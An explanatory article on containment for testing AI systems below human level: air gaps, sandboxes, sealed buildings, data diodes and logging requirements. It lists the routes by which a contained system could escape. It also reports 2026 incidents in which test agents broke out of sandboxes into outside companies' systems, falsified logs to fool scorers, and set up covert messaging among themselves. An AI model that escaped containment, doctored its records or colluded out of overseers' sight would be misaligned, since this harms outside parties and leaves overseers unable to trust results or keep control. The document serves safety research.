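# Laboratory precautions for testing AI systems below human level: sealed facilities, isolation and hardware destruction

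## What the precautions guard against and who proposed them

Laboratory precautions for artificial intelligence keep a system under test from affecting anything outside the test. In the simplest version, a computer stands in a locked room with no cable or radio link to any other machine. One person at a terminal sets the system a task and reads its output, while a separate recorder keeps everything that passes between them. After the run, the staff wipe the disks and reload the machine from a clean copy, or they destroy the hardware. Microbiologists handle dangerous organisms in much the same way, with a sealed room, few visitors and sterilisation at the end.

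Containment is the general name for keeping a system under test from affecting anything outside its test environment without permission. Some writers call it boxing or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat the three words as synonyms in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote that the container should also protect the researchers' observations. A system that could edit its own log could mislead the researchers without escaping the test environment.

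Two kinds of barrier come up constantly, air gaps and sandboxes. An air-gapped computer has no physical or wireless data connection to outside networks. A sandbox is a software-enforced environment that limits what a program can reach, on machines that may themselves be connected. If the sandbox has a flaw, the program may be able to reach the internet. An air gap removes that route, but without a sandbox the program may be free to rewrite everything on the machine.

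A prehuman AI is a system whose general ability is below a human's, though it may exceed humans in particular skills. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies the word to anything from an infant-like or tool-level program to a fairly mature system still well short of human level, though Yudkowsky preferred "infrahuman" for the mature kind. It is unclear whether he coined the word, and it works better as a description than as a technical term because there is no agreed test for the boundary. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, was superhuman at chess but useless at everything else. A system with similarly narrow superhuman ability in computer security would need strong containment despite being below human level overall.

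### Four routes out of a test

The dangers that Babcock and colleagues describe involve four routes by which a contained system could affect the world, and each route has its own precaution.

1. Data connections. The obvious case is a live line to the internet, over which a system could send messages, use other computers or copy itself. A less obvious one is a hidden channel between two experiments that share hardware. The precautions are an air gap, a sandbox where the machines have to stay connected, or an offline environment, which offers stored or simulated copies of outside resources in place of live ones.
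2. People. A system that cannot reach the network may still reach somebody who can. Operators can fall for an argument or a trick, and they can also do the damage unprompted: developers working behind an air gap sometimes make a forbidden connection just to get round a technical problem. The precaution is to limit who talks to the system and how much it can tell them. The person who talks to it, or who decides what may leave the laboratory, is the gatekeeper.
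3. Physical equipment. A computer is a physical object as well as a calculator. It gives off radio noise, its components carry their own built-in software, and somebody may have attached a robot arm or a laboratory instrument to it. The precautions here are a sealed laboratory, built so that nothing leaves except through a controlled exit, together with shielding and strict limits on which devices the system can operate.
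4. Copies left behind. Switching off the machine does not remove what a run has written. Data can survive in the unused space of a disk, in the built-in software of a component, or in output files that someone takes away. Against this there is secure reset, which returns hardware to a known clean state, and sanitisation, which makes stored data unrecoverable by overwriting it, erasing its encryption keys or destroying the device.

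The routes can combine. If a program on an air-gapped machine leaves a file on a disk, and a hurried researcher plugs that disk into a connected laptop, the file is now on a network even though the air gap was intact throughout the test. This is one reason Babcock and colleagues don't treat an air gap as sufficient. It reduces the number of channels, but it doesn't protect the test data or keep the hardware clean.

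### Keeping a system in and keeping thieves out

Developers also guard their systems against theft, which is easily confused with containment because both involve locked rooms and restricted networks. Protection against theft keeps out people who usually want the weights, the file of numbers, produced by training, that defines a model. Containment deals with a program already running on the laboratory's own hardware, with whatever access its testers have given it.

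A measure can protect against theft without helping to contain the system, or the reverse. Encrypting a stored model protects it if someone steals the disk, but doesn't contain the model while it runs, because it is then decrypted. Allowing the system to answer only multiple-choice questions restricts the system but doesn't stop a thief. An air gap helps with both. Sometimes the two aims conflict, because containment calls for detailed records of the system's internal state, and those records could also be stolen.

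Containment and protection against theft overlap. A system that copied its own weights to an outside server would produce the same result as a theft, and a thief who takes the weights ends containment because he does not have to run them in a sealed room. A laboratory therefore needs both kinds of protection, and evidence of one does not show that it has the other. In ordinary computer security, the closest practice to containment is malware analysis, in which analysts deliberately run hostile code to watch what it does. Babcock and colleagues took some tools from that field but found its requirements too different for the tools to be used unchanged.

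### Who proposed what

Eric Drexler's sealed laboratory of the 1980s predates all the proposals below, but he meant it for molecular machinery. In the AI literature, Yudkowsky discussed containment in a book-length document of 2001. He wanted to build systems with benevolent goals, and he thought a careful designer should assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He wrote that a hostile AI of more than human intelligence would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if its makers kept it in the room described at the start, a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal.

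For primitive systems, though, Yudkowsky proposed a mechanical safeguard. If a program improves its own code about 1,000 times on an average day, a counter would page the programmers, save the program's state and shut it down if it made 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. The counter has to check after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour. In a gentler variant, the program stops improving itself at 50,000 and shuts down only if the count still reaches 51,000. Yudkowsky called the device makeshift, and a few very large improvements would not trigger it, because it ignores their size. He still recommended it for any self-improving program. He pointed to Eurisko, an early program made of rules that could rewrite other rules, which Douglas Lenat switched on with no safeguard against a runaway except that one happened to be impossible.

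The same document describes a "flight recorder", a complete and precisely timed log of every input, from which engineers could reconstruct the system's state at any past moment. A version that uses fewer resources writes the system's train of thought to storage that the system cannot alter. Both are meant to ensure that an undesirable plan leaves a trace before the system can hide it, but neither stops anything from getting out.

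The next step was to restrict what the system may do. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They were considering superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy's work on confinement from the same period dealt with the answers themselves. According to Babcock and colleagues, he classified levels of communication by how much information passes, proposed a protocol designed to keep hidden messages out of the system's output, and developed a notion of safe questions. The strictest form allows the system only a small number of multiple-choice answers, which makes it hard for the system to manipulate anyone but also hard for people to learn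 much from it or put it to much use.

That cost is where the 2016 paper starts. Babcock and colleagues thought the existing proposals too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt, and asked whether lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They had in mind the first experimental systems at around human level, built by people who do not fully understand them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for such systems. Their main contribution was a specification. A container should

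- block unintended channels in and out;
- protect logs and debugging information from the system;
- allow automatic checks that halt a run when something looks wrong;
- make every run exactly repeatable;
- permit a secure reset afterwards;
- keep simultaneous experiments from communicating.

Some of these precautions have purposes besides preventing escape. The automatic checks are meant to catch a system that has broken through part of its container, but they also catch ordinary malfunctions. Protected logs and repeatable runs are mainly meant to ensure that researchers can trust their test results. The earlier proposals mostly didn't address this, though Yudkowsky's flight recorder is an exception.

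The 2017 guidelines widened this to seven problems, among them the attacker's likely abilities, the trade-off between security and usability, and the human factor. They also recommended combining several dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. On usability, Babcock and colleagues worried that a container might work only until a frustrated researcher disabled something essential to get on with the job.

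In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin (2021) tried to combine all the known ideas into one design. He modeled it on a nuclear power station, where most of the engineering keeps the chain reaction steady and a concrete shell is there in case that fails. His design arranges more than fifty measures in four levels: a system design that fails safely, limits on the system's capabilities with automatic cut-offs, isolation from the outside world, and ways to stop a system that has already escaped. He considers unlimited self-improvement the most important thing to prevent. He claims a fairly high chance of containing a system of about human level, but no chance worth relying on of containing a superintelligence. Because he expects any container to fail eventually, he also wants the most capable systems to be run as few times as possible.

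*Boxing AIs*, a later checklist by Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi, lists precautions for companies to take during training and before release of medium- to high-risk models. By then the focus had shifted from hypothetical superintelligence to products in development. Yudkowsky's counter, one of the oldest proposals, is still the one that best fits systems below human level.

### The premise and the doubt

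All of these proposals rest on the premise that a system nobody yet understands may act against its testers' wishes. It could do so without malice or a hostile goal. Babcock and colleagues give the example of an AGI whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. As it explores the game, it finds bugs, which to the system are just more features of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game. The system does the same, and its score jumps. It then finds a flaw in the software that runs the game and escapes that software too, and its score jumps again. It is now running code on a real server, and has twice received an enormous reward for leaving the environment that contained it.

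The paper adds a more general argument, adapted from Steve Omohundro's work on the drives that AI systems might share. Whatever a system's final goal is, it would be served by intermediate goals such as passing the test, controlling the test environment and making copies of itself elsewhere. The argument applies to systems that have goals and know they are being tested, and the paper says that not every design would behave this way. One objection can be drawn from Yudkowsky, who argued that human selfishness is the product of a long evolution and that complicated instincts do not appear in source code by themselves, so it is a mistake to expect an AI to want what a captive person would want. That seems right, and it counts against picturing the AI as a resentful prisoner, but it counts much less against the Mario case, where the behavior results from a badly specified score. The case for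 containment needs only the premise that defects and badly chosen objectives are common in new software and may have far-reaching effects in a capable program.

The main doubt is whether a container would hold. Babcock and colleagues collect three versions of this doubt. Ray Kurzweil held that intelligence is inherently impossible to control. Yudkowsky doubts the gatekeeper, because in role-playing experiments he played the AI and talked people into releasing him. Vernor Vinge called confinement impractical in the long run, but one could accept that and still think a sealed room worth having for a year of tests. The 2017 guidelines take roughly that position. They describe containment as a tool for testing systems while researchers develop better safeguards, and state that there is no reason to think existing isolation software would withstand an intelligence greater than human.

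Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building off-switches, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Breaches of test environments in 2026 have also made the strength of containment a practical concern.

This doubt should matter less for prehuman systems, since all three versions of it concern more capable systems. Turchin suggests that there may be a threshold below which a system is useful but unable to break its containment from the inside. It is hard to know which side of the threshold a system is on when choosing its container, because testing is the main way to find out how capable it is. Babcock and colleagues point out that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, and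 may then run without the safeguards it would need. They therefore wanted a container that would stay secure even if the system inside proved much more intelligent than its testers had expected. In 2016 no available software met all of their requirements.

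## Sealing the building and the machines

Besides locking the doors, the builders of a sealed laboratory have to deal separately with radio signals that pass through the walls, power cables and cooling pipes that cross them, and staff who carry phones in and out every day.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a building in detail. The draft standard is meant to protect AI developers against theft by the most capable states, and it takes most of its physical rules from those the US government applies to rooms holding intelligence secrets. It calls the protected area a Red Zone. Most of the zone's features block routes out of a test as well as routes in, though some do so only by accident.

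### The parts of a sealed facility

People enter a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect anyone following close behind. Two authorised people must be present at all times, anyone without the top clearance needs a continuous escort, and all activities are logged. These measures keep strangers from reaching a keyboard and make it hard for a lone employee to take a disk, but they don't stop an authorised person from leaving with an idea they picked up inside.

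Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment stay outside. The machines inside connect only by cable, and staff physically remove or disable any wireless parts. Removal is better for containment because a program that gains full control of a computer may be able to switch a disabled radio back on.

Disks and other media need separate rules for entering and leaving the laboratory. Under the draft, incoming data waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. The rule for leaving matters more when the aim is to contain a system, because a disk used in a test may carry something the system wrote to it. A strict laboratory would let disks leave only to be shredded.

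The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft bans windows unless a safety code demands them, requires enough soundproofing to defeat an eavesdropper, and applies the same standard to every opening for air, power or fire suppression. There is radio shielding inside the walls, and the machines that handle the most valuable models also sit in shielded racks. US government specialists call protection against stray signals TEMPEST. It is meant to stop eavesdroppers, but shielding that blocks a computer's radio noise also stops a program from using that noise to transmit data. Few commercial buildings are likely to have this shielding. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls of this kind outside classified sites.

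Power cables are a less obvious way for information to leak out. A computer draws more current when it works harder, so someone measuring the supply from outside can learn something about its activity. Thiergart and colleagues address this with dedicated power conditioning equipment, which keeps these changes in current from reaching the outside line. A generator and batteries inside the perimeter would go further, since no power cable would cross the wall. This is feasible for a small test laboratory, but a large data centre would need its own power station.

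Shared services are the least settled part of the design. If two sites share a cooling plant, its control system may connect them even though their computers have no common network. This is a building-scale version of the hidden channels that Babcock and colleagues worried about between experiments on shared hardware. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression among their open questions. Separate services for each site would be the safe choice, but would cost more.

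The alarms show most clearly that the building is designed to keep intruders out. Guards have to respond within 5 minutes where secret material is stored in the open, and within 15 minutes where it is in approved containers. That may be fast enough to catch a burglar, but a program with a working connection could send out a lot of data in 5 minutes without setting off a motion sensor.

### Drexler's sealed laboratory

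In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a sealed laboratory designed to keep its contents in and intruders out. He was writing about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom, and replicators, which would also copy themselves. He wanted the public to have only limited assemblers, able to make a fixed range of products. The laboratory would let scientists and engineers experiment with freely programmable ones.

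As Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, describes it, the whole device is the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. At one end is a sphere made of concentric layers. From the outside in, these are:

- a layer of sensors that detects any attempt to remove or puncture it;
- a thick shell of diamond composite;
- a layer of thermal insulation;
- a peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidiser, laced with igniters, which is the demolition charge;
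- a smaller composite shell;
- a second layer of sensors;
- the working space, no wider than a human hair.

If anything penetrates either sensor layer, from outside or inside, the charge automatically burns in a fraction of a second. The contents turn to gas almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, and the diamond shell holds the pressure until the gas cools. Each sensor layer has many sublayers, so that one can make up for flaws in another.

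Only information may leave the sphere, along fine wires that also carry power. The user moves a simulated arm on a screen while a real arm moves real molecules inside the sphere. If the work produces a useful design, the public reviews its safety, and limited assemblers can then make it outside. A later restatement by the Foresight Institute adds that the user could work remotely, so a researcher in Texas could run experiments in Maine. The laboratory would be accountable to regulators for ensuring that only information gets out.

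Much of the design's strength comes from the difference in scale. Drexler notes that the protective layers surround something about a millionth their size. The Foresight Institute compares a centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device to a wall kilometres thick around a person. But Drexler considered sealed laboratories and limited assemblers only delaying tactics, because somebody would eventually develop the technology independently. He also warned that no fixed wall would withstand large-scale, organised malice, though he was writing there about defence against replicators already loose in the world.

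### From matter to information

The sealed laboratory Drexler proposed for replicators would not reliably contain an AI system, because it lets information out and an AI system is information.

Drexler's design could let information out because a design for a replicator does nothing until somebody builds it, and the limited assemblers in public hands would be designed not to build it. The replicator itself, which was the danger, stayed inside. But a complete copy of a program is the program itself, and many computers outside the laboratory can run it. The wire that was harmless in Drexler's design is therefore the dangerous part of an AI laboratory, and the diamond shell blocks only physical escape, which the system doesn't need.

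The demolition charge has the same weakness. It goes off when something breaks the wall, so a file sent out over the permitted wire won't trigger it. By the time anyone notices, the copy is already outside, and destroying the original won't delete it.

How well sealing works depends on what is leaving. The system itself is the easiest thing to contain, at least if it is large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone. Thiergart and colleagues build on this with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold the weights. They have not yet fixed a rate, but at one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to send.

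The limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much bigger than the output people legitimately need from it, as its proposers state. Many prehuman systems won't meet this condition. Sending a five-gigabyte model over the same connection would take about eleven hours. A laboratory testing small systems would need a far lower limit or no outgoing connection.

Small outputs are harder to stop. A short program written by the system, or its answer to a question, can cross the boundary in a fraction of a second, and the answer has to get out for the test to be useful. Shielding and doors don't help here, so protection has to come from whoever inspects the output and decides what to do with it. Drexler's public review carries over rather well to systems below human level, because a reviewer has a reasonable chance of understanding what a less capable system produced. The reviewer has much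 less chance of understanding code from a system with superhuman skill in computer security.

Ideas are the hardest thing to keep inside the building because people carry them out in their heads. In a study of the know-how behind AI progress, RAND, a US research organisation, found such insights far harder to contain than model weights, since they are spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise. The study dealt with companies protecting their own methods, but the same would hold for a method that a system under test discovered, because a researcher who understood it could leave through the mantrap and still know it.

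A sealed building is most useful against large files, stray signals and unauthorised hardware. It does little to stop someone from deliberately taking out small outputs. Two other parts of Drexler's design do apply to AI testing. People stay outside the sealed space, which removes most of the errors they could make in it. Experiments inside are unrestricted, but a pause is compulsory before anything is released.

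### How often biological laboratories leak

Biologists have run sealed laboratories for decades, so they have a record of failures, which AI researchers mostly lack. They grade laboratories by the danger of the organisms inside. At biosafety level 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, staff can work on an open bench and wash their hands afterwards. Level 2, for moderately dangerous organisms, adds restricted entry, protective clothing and ventilated cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. At level 3, for serious infections that can spread through the air, two sets of self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the corridor, and the ventilation draws air inwards. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola. Staff wear air-fed suits or work through the gloves of a sealed cabinet, and they shower on the way out. The laboratory has its own air supply and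 filtered exhaust. Some AI developers have borrowed the numbering for their own safety levels.

The broadest count of failures comes from *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), a scoping review of journal articles and media reports. It found 309 people infected in laboratories, in 94 reports covering 51 pathogens. Eight died, three of them from meningococcal infection and two from plague.

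*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* draws on the same review and attributes 69.3% of the events to procedural errors by staff. (It calls the 309 "incidents", but the review counted people, and one incident can infect several.) It also lists six escapes of the SARS virus in 2003: one from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, four from one level 3 laboratory in China, and one from a laboratory in Taiwan at level 4, the highest level of physical containment.

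The true number of infections over the 22 years is almost certainly higher than three hundred. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* reports that few countries require laboratories to disclose accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. The review's total also can't be used to calculate a rate of leaks per laboratory, because nobody knows how many level 3 laboratories exist.

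Reporting laboratory incidents is compulsory in Canada. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures, or about one a week. An exposure is not an infection, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 309, but it suggests that many incidents never reach a journal or a newspaper.

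US records come closest to giving a rate of laboratory infections. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories filed 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of the reports involved infections, with no deaths and no spread to anyone else. About 10,600 workers had approved access to the most dangerous agents in 2010. If the workforce was that size throughout the period, there was roughly one reported infection per 7,000 worker-years.

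These figures support the use of sealed laboratories. Small failures are routine, but few lead to anything worse, as should be the case with several layers of protection. Most failures start when a person skips a step or makes a mistake, which can happen in AI laboratories too.

However, AI systems may be harder to contain than microbes in some ways and easier in others. A capable system might look for gaps in a procedure, which a microbe doesn't do, so the safety record of biological laboratories may overstate how well their methods would work for AI. But a few virus particles can start an outbreak, while half of a weights file is probably useless. A worker can also carry a virus home without knowing it, but he could do that with a terabyte of data only if it were on a device he should not have had.

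### Security Level 5

The building described at the start of this section belongs to a scheme of five security levels, which RAND set out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* and ranked by the strength of the attacker each should stop. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), has to withstand an attacker that Thiergart and colleagues compare to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and spend several years and up to a billion dollars on a single operation.

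Their draft puts the most valuable models in Weight Enclaves, isolated areas inside a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Experiments that a model devises run outside the enclave, in a confined environment on the larger network.

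The draft counts misaligned models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as insider threats. Thiergart and colleagues say the defences against such models overlap substantially with those against states, but this version has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Its requirements can still be sorted by how they would affect a system trying to get out.

| Requirement | Effect on a thief | Effect on a system under test |
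|---|---|---|
| Mantraps and two-person rule | Keep out strangers and hinder a lone insider | Make it harder for one person to carry something out for it |
| Radio shielding, no wireless devices | Prevent eavesdropping | Remove wireless exits |
| No outside network connection | Blocks remote attack | Blocks direct escape to the internet |
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes stealing large weights very slow | Holds a large model, but not a short file or an answer |
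| Signed code only | Keeps hostile software out of the enclave | Stops it from running new code of its own there |
| Chips that hide their memory from the host computer | Protect weights on a compromised machine | Little, because the model runs inside the protected chip |
| Staff vetting | Screens out likely spies | Little, because an honest person can still fall for a trick |

The first five rows, mostly physical measures, would help to contain a system. The arrangement for experiments would also help, because if code written by a model breaks out of its confined environment, it is still on a network with no outside connection. But that network may cover several data centres and an office in San Francisco, with everyone who works in them. Escape into that network would be a serious failure even if nothing reached the internet, and it would expose far more people and machines to the system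 than a single sealed room would.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Their draft lets a company's own security chief certify the facility, but they ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government inspection.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design closer to a laboratory for running a finished model, with strictly partitioned systems and links that can physically carry data in only one direction. The design limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access, and RAND acknowledges that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use. These constraints matter less in a test laboratory, which has no customers to serve and can wait a day for results. RAND believes proven technology is enough to build such a centre now.

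### Plans and existing buildings

It is unclear whether any AI developer already tests systems in a physically sealed facility, since a company or government could do so without announcing it. The published work is largely about buildings that do not exist yet. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping, and Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft focuses on construction and hardware because developers cannot add those at short notice.

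Standards are at an equally early stage. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. By July 2026 there were several candidates. The agenda of a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for the less demanding Level 3, and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A company's promise of "containment" is weak evidence that it has a sealed laboratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve developers and used "containment measures" to mean information security controls against theft or a model copying itself out. A developer could meet that definition with good network security in an ordinary data centre. The paper also found that measures against loss of control were badly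 underdeveloped across the industry, and that companies typically described open research directions instead of specific precautions.

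## Cutting the connection to outside networks

Thick walls and locked doors make little difference if a test machine has an ordinary internet connection. Laboratories can cut that connection to different degrees, and people call all of them "isolated". This table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What enforces it | What staff have to trust | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
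| Filter on a connected machine | Software rules that allow or refuse each connection | The rules, the software under them and whoever maintains both | Anything the rules allow |
| Single approved service | The same kind of rules, with one exception | Also the service, and everything it can reach | Requests out and replies in |
| Private network | The lack of any route from the internal network to the internet | Every machine on the network, since one may have a second connection | Traffic between internal machines |
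| One-way transfer hardware | A link that can physically carry signals in only one direction | The device, its installation and the absence of other links | Data in the permitted direction |
| Full air gap | The absence of any data connection | The people who carry data across | Disks, printouts and whatever people remember |

Filters are the easiest measure to adopt. Babcock and colleagues class filters and sandboxes as light containment, meaning measures convenient enough that researchers will use them. But when they searched a public database of software flaws for their 2017 guidelines, they found a critical vulnerability from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. The same was true of virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones.

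### Getting software packages into a test

A test might require a system to repair a broken program that needs a dozen software packages. Programmers normally download these packages of ready-made code from a public registry.

A filter lets the test machine contact the registry directly and blocks all other addresses. But a public registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so the filter also has to block uploads, or the system could publish something over the same connection.

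With a single approved service, the test machine requests packages from an internal server, which fetches them and keeps copies for later use. The test machine has no internet connection, but the server needs one. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used this arrangement for its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", and Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, counted exactly one permitted network path. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in the server's software and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. "Highly isolated" fairly described the test machines' own connections, but their isolation depended on the security of the server's software.

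On a private network, staff copy the software packages to an internal server before the test, and that server has no route to the internet. An AI system that took over the server would gain the packages and control of a machine on the internal network, but it could not reach the internet unless another machine on that network had a connection. The drawback is that any package staff forget is unavailable until they add it.

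A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, makes it possible to add software packages during the test. According to ISA, a professional society for industrial automation, nobody can reprogram a diode to carry data both ways, as they could a firewall, because the limit is in the hardware. An outside computer could send in new packages every night. The system inside can't request packages through the diode, so the sender has to guess what the test will need, or a member of staff has to pass on the request.

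The computers at either end of a diode still run ordinary software. The certification document for one product, from OPSWAT (2024), covers the sending and receiving modules but leaves out the web interface, the configuration database and several other components on the same machines. A flaw in these could let a bad package in. It shouldn't let anything out, because the diode would still stop a system that took over the receiving computer from sending data back.

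The direction of the diode therefore matters. Industrial plants often point theirs outwards, so that engineers can watch the machinery from elsewhere while nobody outside can send it commands. A diode installed that way wouldn't contain an AI system, because the system could send out a copy of itself.

With a full air gap, somebody writes the packages to a disk, checks it and carries it in. The glossary definition reproduced by Synac allows this, provided that data crosses only by hand, under human control. A US government definition, in NIST's *logical perimeter*, is stricter. It includes within a system's boundary everyone who receives its output without a reliable human review, and places the air gap where that review happens. By that standard, if someone carries out a disk without checking it, there is no air gap between the system and whoever receives the disk.

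For this test, a copy of the required packages stored on a private network would probably be enough. Staff usually know in advance which packages a program needs, and a fixed copy also ensures that every run uses the same versions.

An air gap also requires the model itself to be inside it. In many tests, only the commands run in the sandbox, while the model runs on its developer's servers and sends instructions over a network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out rules for outside evaluators in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The rules ban internet access by default but permit one connection, to the interface through which the sandbox exchanges messages with the model, and require the access keys for that interface to be kept outside the sandbox. An evaluator who wanted a full air gap would need a copy of the model's weights, which developers try hard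 not to share. Small systems below human level are easier to test this way because the whole model may fit on one disconnected machine.

### Why "internet off" is not an air gap

Telling an AI system that it has no internet access leaves any existing connection in place. A laboratory can switch off access in software, but the setting can be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest was from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July.

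It is fairly easy to see whether a cable is plugged in, but a software setting has to be tested on every machine and again after every change, so Anthropic now requires a check before each evaluation. It also wants prompts to tell the system not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no internet access. The old wording made matters worse because a system that believed it had no access could mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise.

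Even a correct setting may block only direct connections. In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI distinguishes these from transitive connections, which pass through another machine. If a test machine can reach a server that has internet access, an AI system that gains control of the server can reach the internet too. OpenAI now bars both kinds of access in its high-risk tests, though the tests can still use a service that holds cached internet material. It enforces the ban around the sandbox and again around the whole cluster of machines.

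OpenAI has also added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. They are needed because a program with enough control of a computer can rewrite the software rules stored on it, though it cannot plug in a cable that has been removed.

The term "air gap" is also used loosely. TechTarget, a technology publisher, lists a "logical air gap" as one type, in which systems share a network but are kept apart by measures such as encryption and access rules. IBM's *What is an air gap?* adds a cloud version, and describes both the logical and cloud versions as less secure than a physical air gap. In the table's terms, a logical air gap is a filter or a private network. A developer who claims to have an air gap should therefore be able to say whether any cable or radio link connects the machines to anything else.

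### What an air gap leaves unprotected

An air gap mainly helps meet one of the six requirements that Babcock and colleagues set for a container in 2016, which is to block unintended channels. It does little for logs, automatic checks, repeatability, secure reset or the separation of experiments, so they thought it insufficient by itself.

A system on an air-gapped machine could corrupt tests without sending anything out of the room. For example, it could delete the record of its failed attempts, earn a good score, and hide a file where the next system on that machine will find it. The developer would then have a false result and might release the system because of it, and the hidden file would compromise the next test.

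The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 suggest that neither company's test systems met all six requirements at the time. Apart from the open connections, the clearest failure was in the logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied OpenAI's July tests from inside the company. The tests were of agents, copies of a model that can run commands as well as write text. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one that had run.

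All the observed falsification was on a small scale, and when the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automatic scorer, not the staff. Even so, it is what the 2016 paper warned about. An air gap would not have prevented it, because the agents were altering records inside the test environment. A log is much safer if a separate machine writes it and the system cannot access that machine.

Present systems do better on automatic checks. Since July, Anthropic has run a classifier, a program that sorts behavior into types, to detect systems that probe their sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's equivalent is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the company is still building the means to end a test automatically if nobody responds. Anthropic's version is better for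 containment, because 30 minutes is a long time to leave a system running once it has a way out. The 2016 paper also says the system should be unable to remove these checks or study them in detail, which is harder for an outsider to verify.

The largest models probably can't be made exactly repeatable. Babcock and colleagues wanted all randomness in a run to come from one recorded starting number, so that the same inputs would always give the same result. But a large model spreads its arithmetic over many chips, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences that result can change an answer. Cutting the connection still makes runs more repeatable, because the system then uses stored copies of websites, which stay the same between runs.

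Virtual machines can keep a program away from the built-in software of a computer's components, where it might leave something behind. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought this protection was weakest for graphics processors, which run most AI models. These chips shared memory with the host computer and lacked the safeguards of ordinary processors. Chips have changed since then, but a laboratory would still need to check the protection on the ones it uses.

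### Keeping simultaneous tests apart

Developers rarely run one test at a time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the shared package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

An air gap around the whole cluster would have kept the agents off the internet, but they could have kept exchanging messages within the cluster. Separation between tests therefore has to be its own requirement. The 2016 paper applies it to experiments that run at the same time or use the same hardware.

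The communication also changed what the tests measured. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments to get results useful to others, even though this was likely to ruin their own task. It is therefore a mistake to treat such a score as the ability of one agent, or to choose a container based on it. A prehuman system that is safe enough alone may not be safe in a group of a thousand.

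OpenAI believes that the habit came from training with a collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped. If so, it would be a problem for any developer who trains models to work in teams, as many want to do.

Separate passwords are not enough to keep tests apart. In the first week of July, after an earlier incident, OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads a shared login to the package service, but a new message board appeared on the service on 8 July. Any service can carry messages between tests if one test can change it and another can see the change. Caches are a common example because they store whatever people request.

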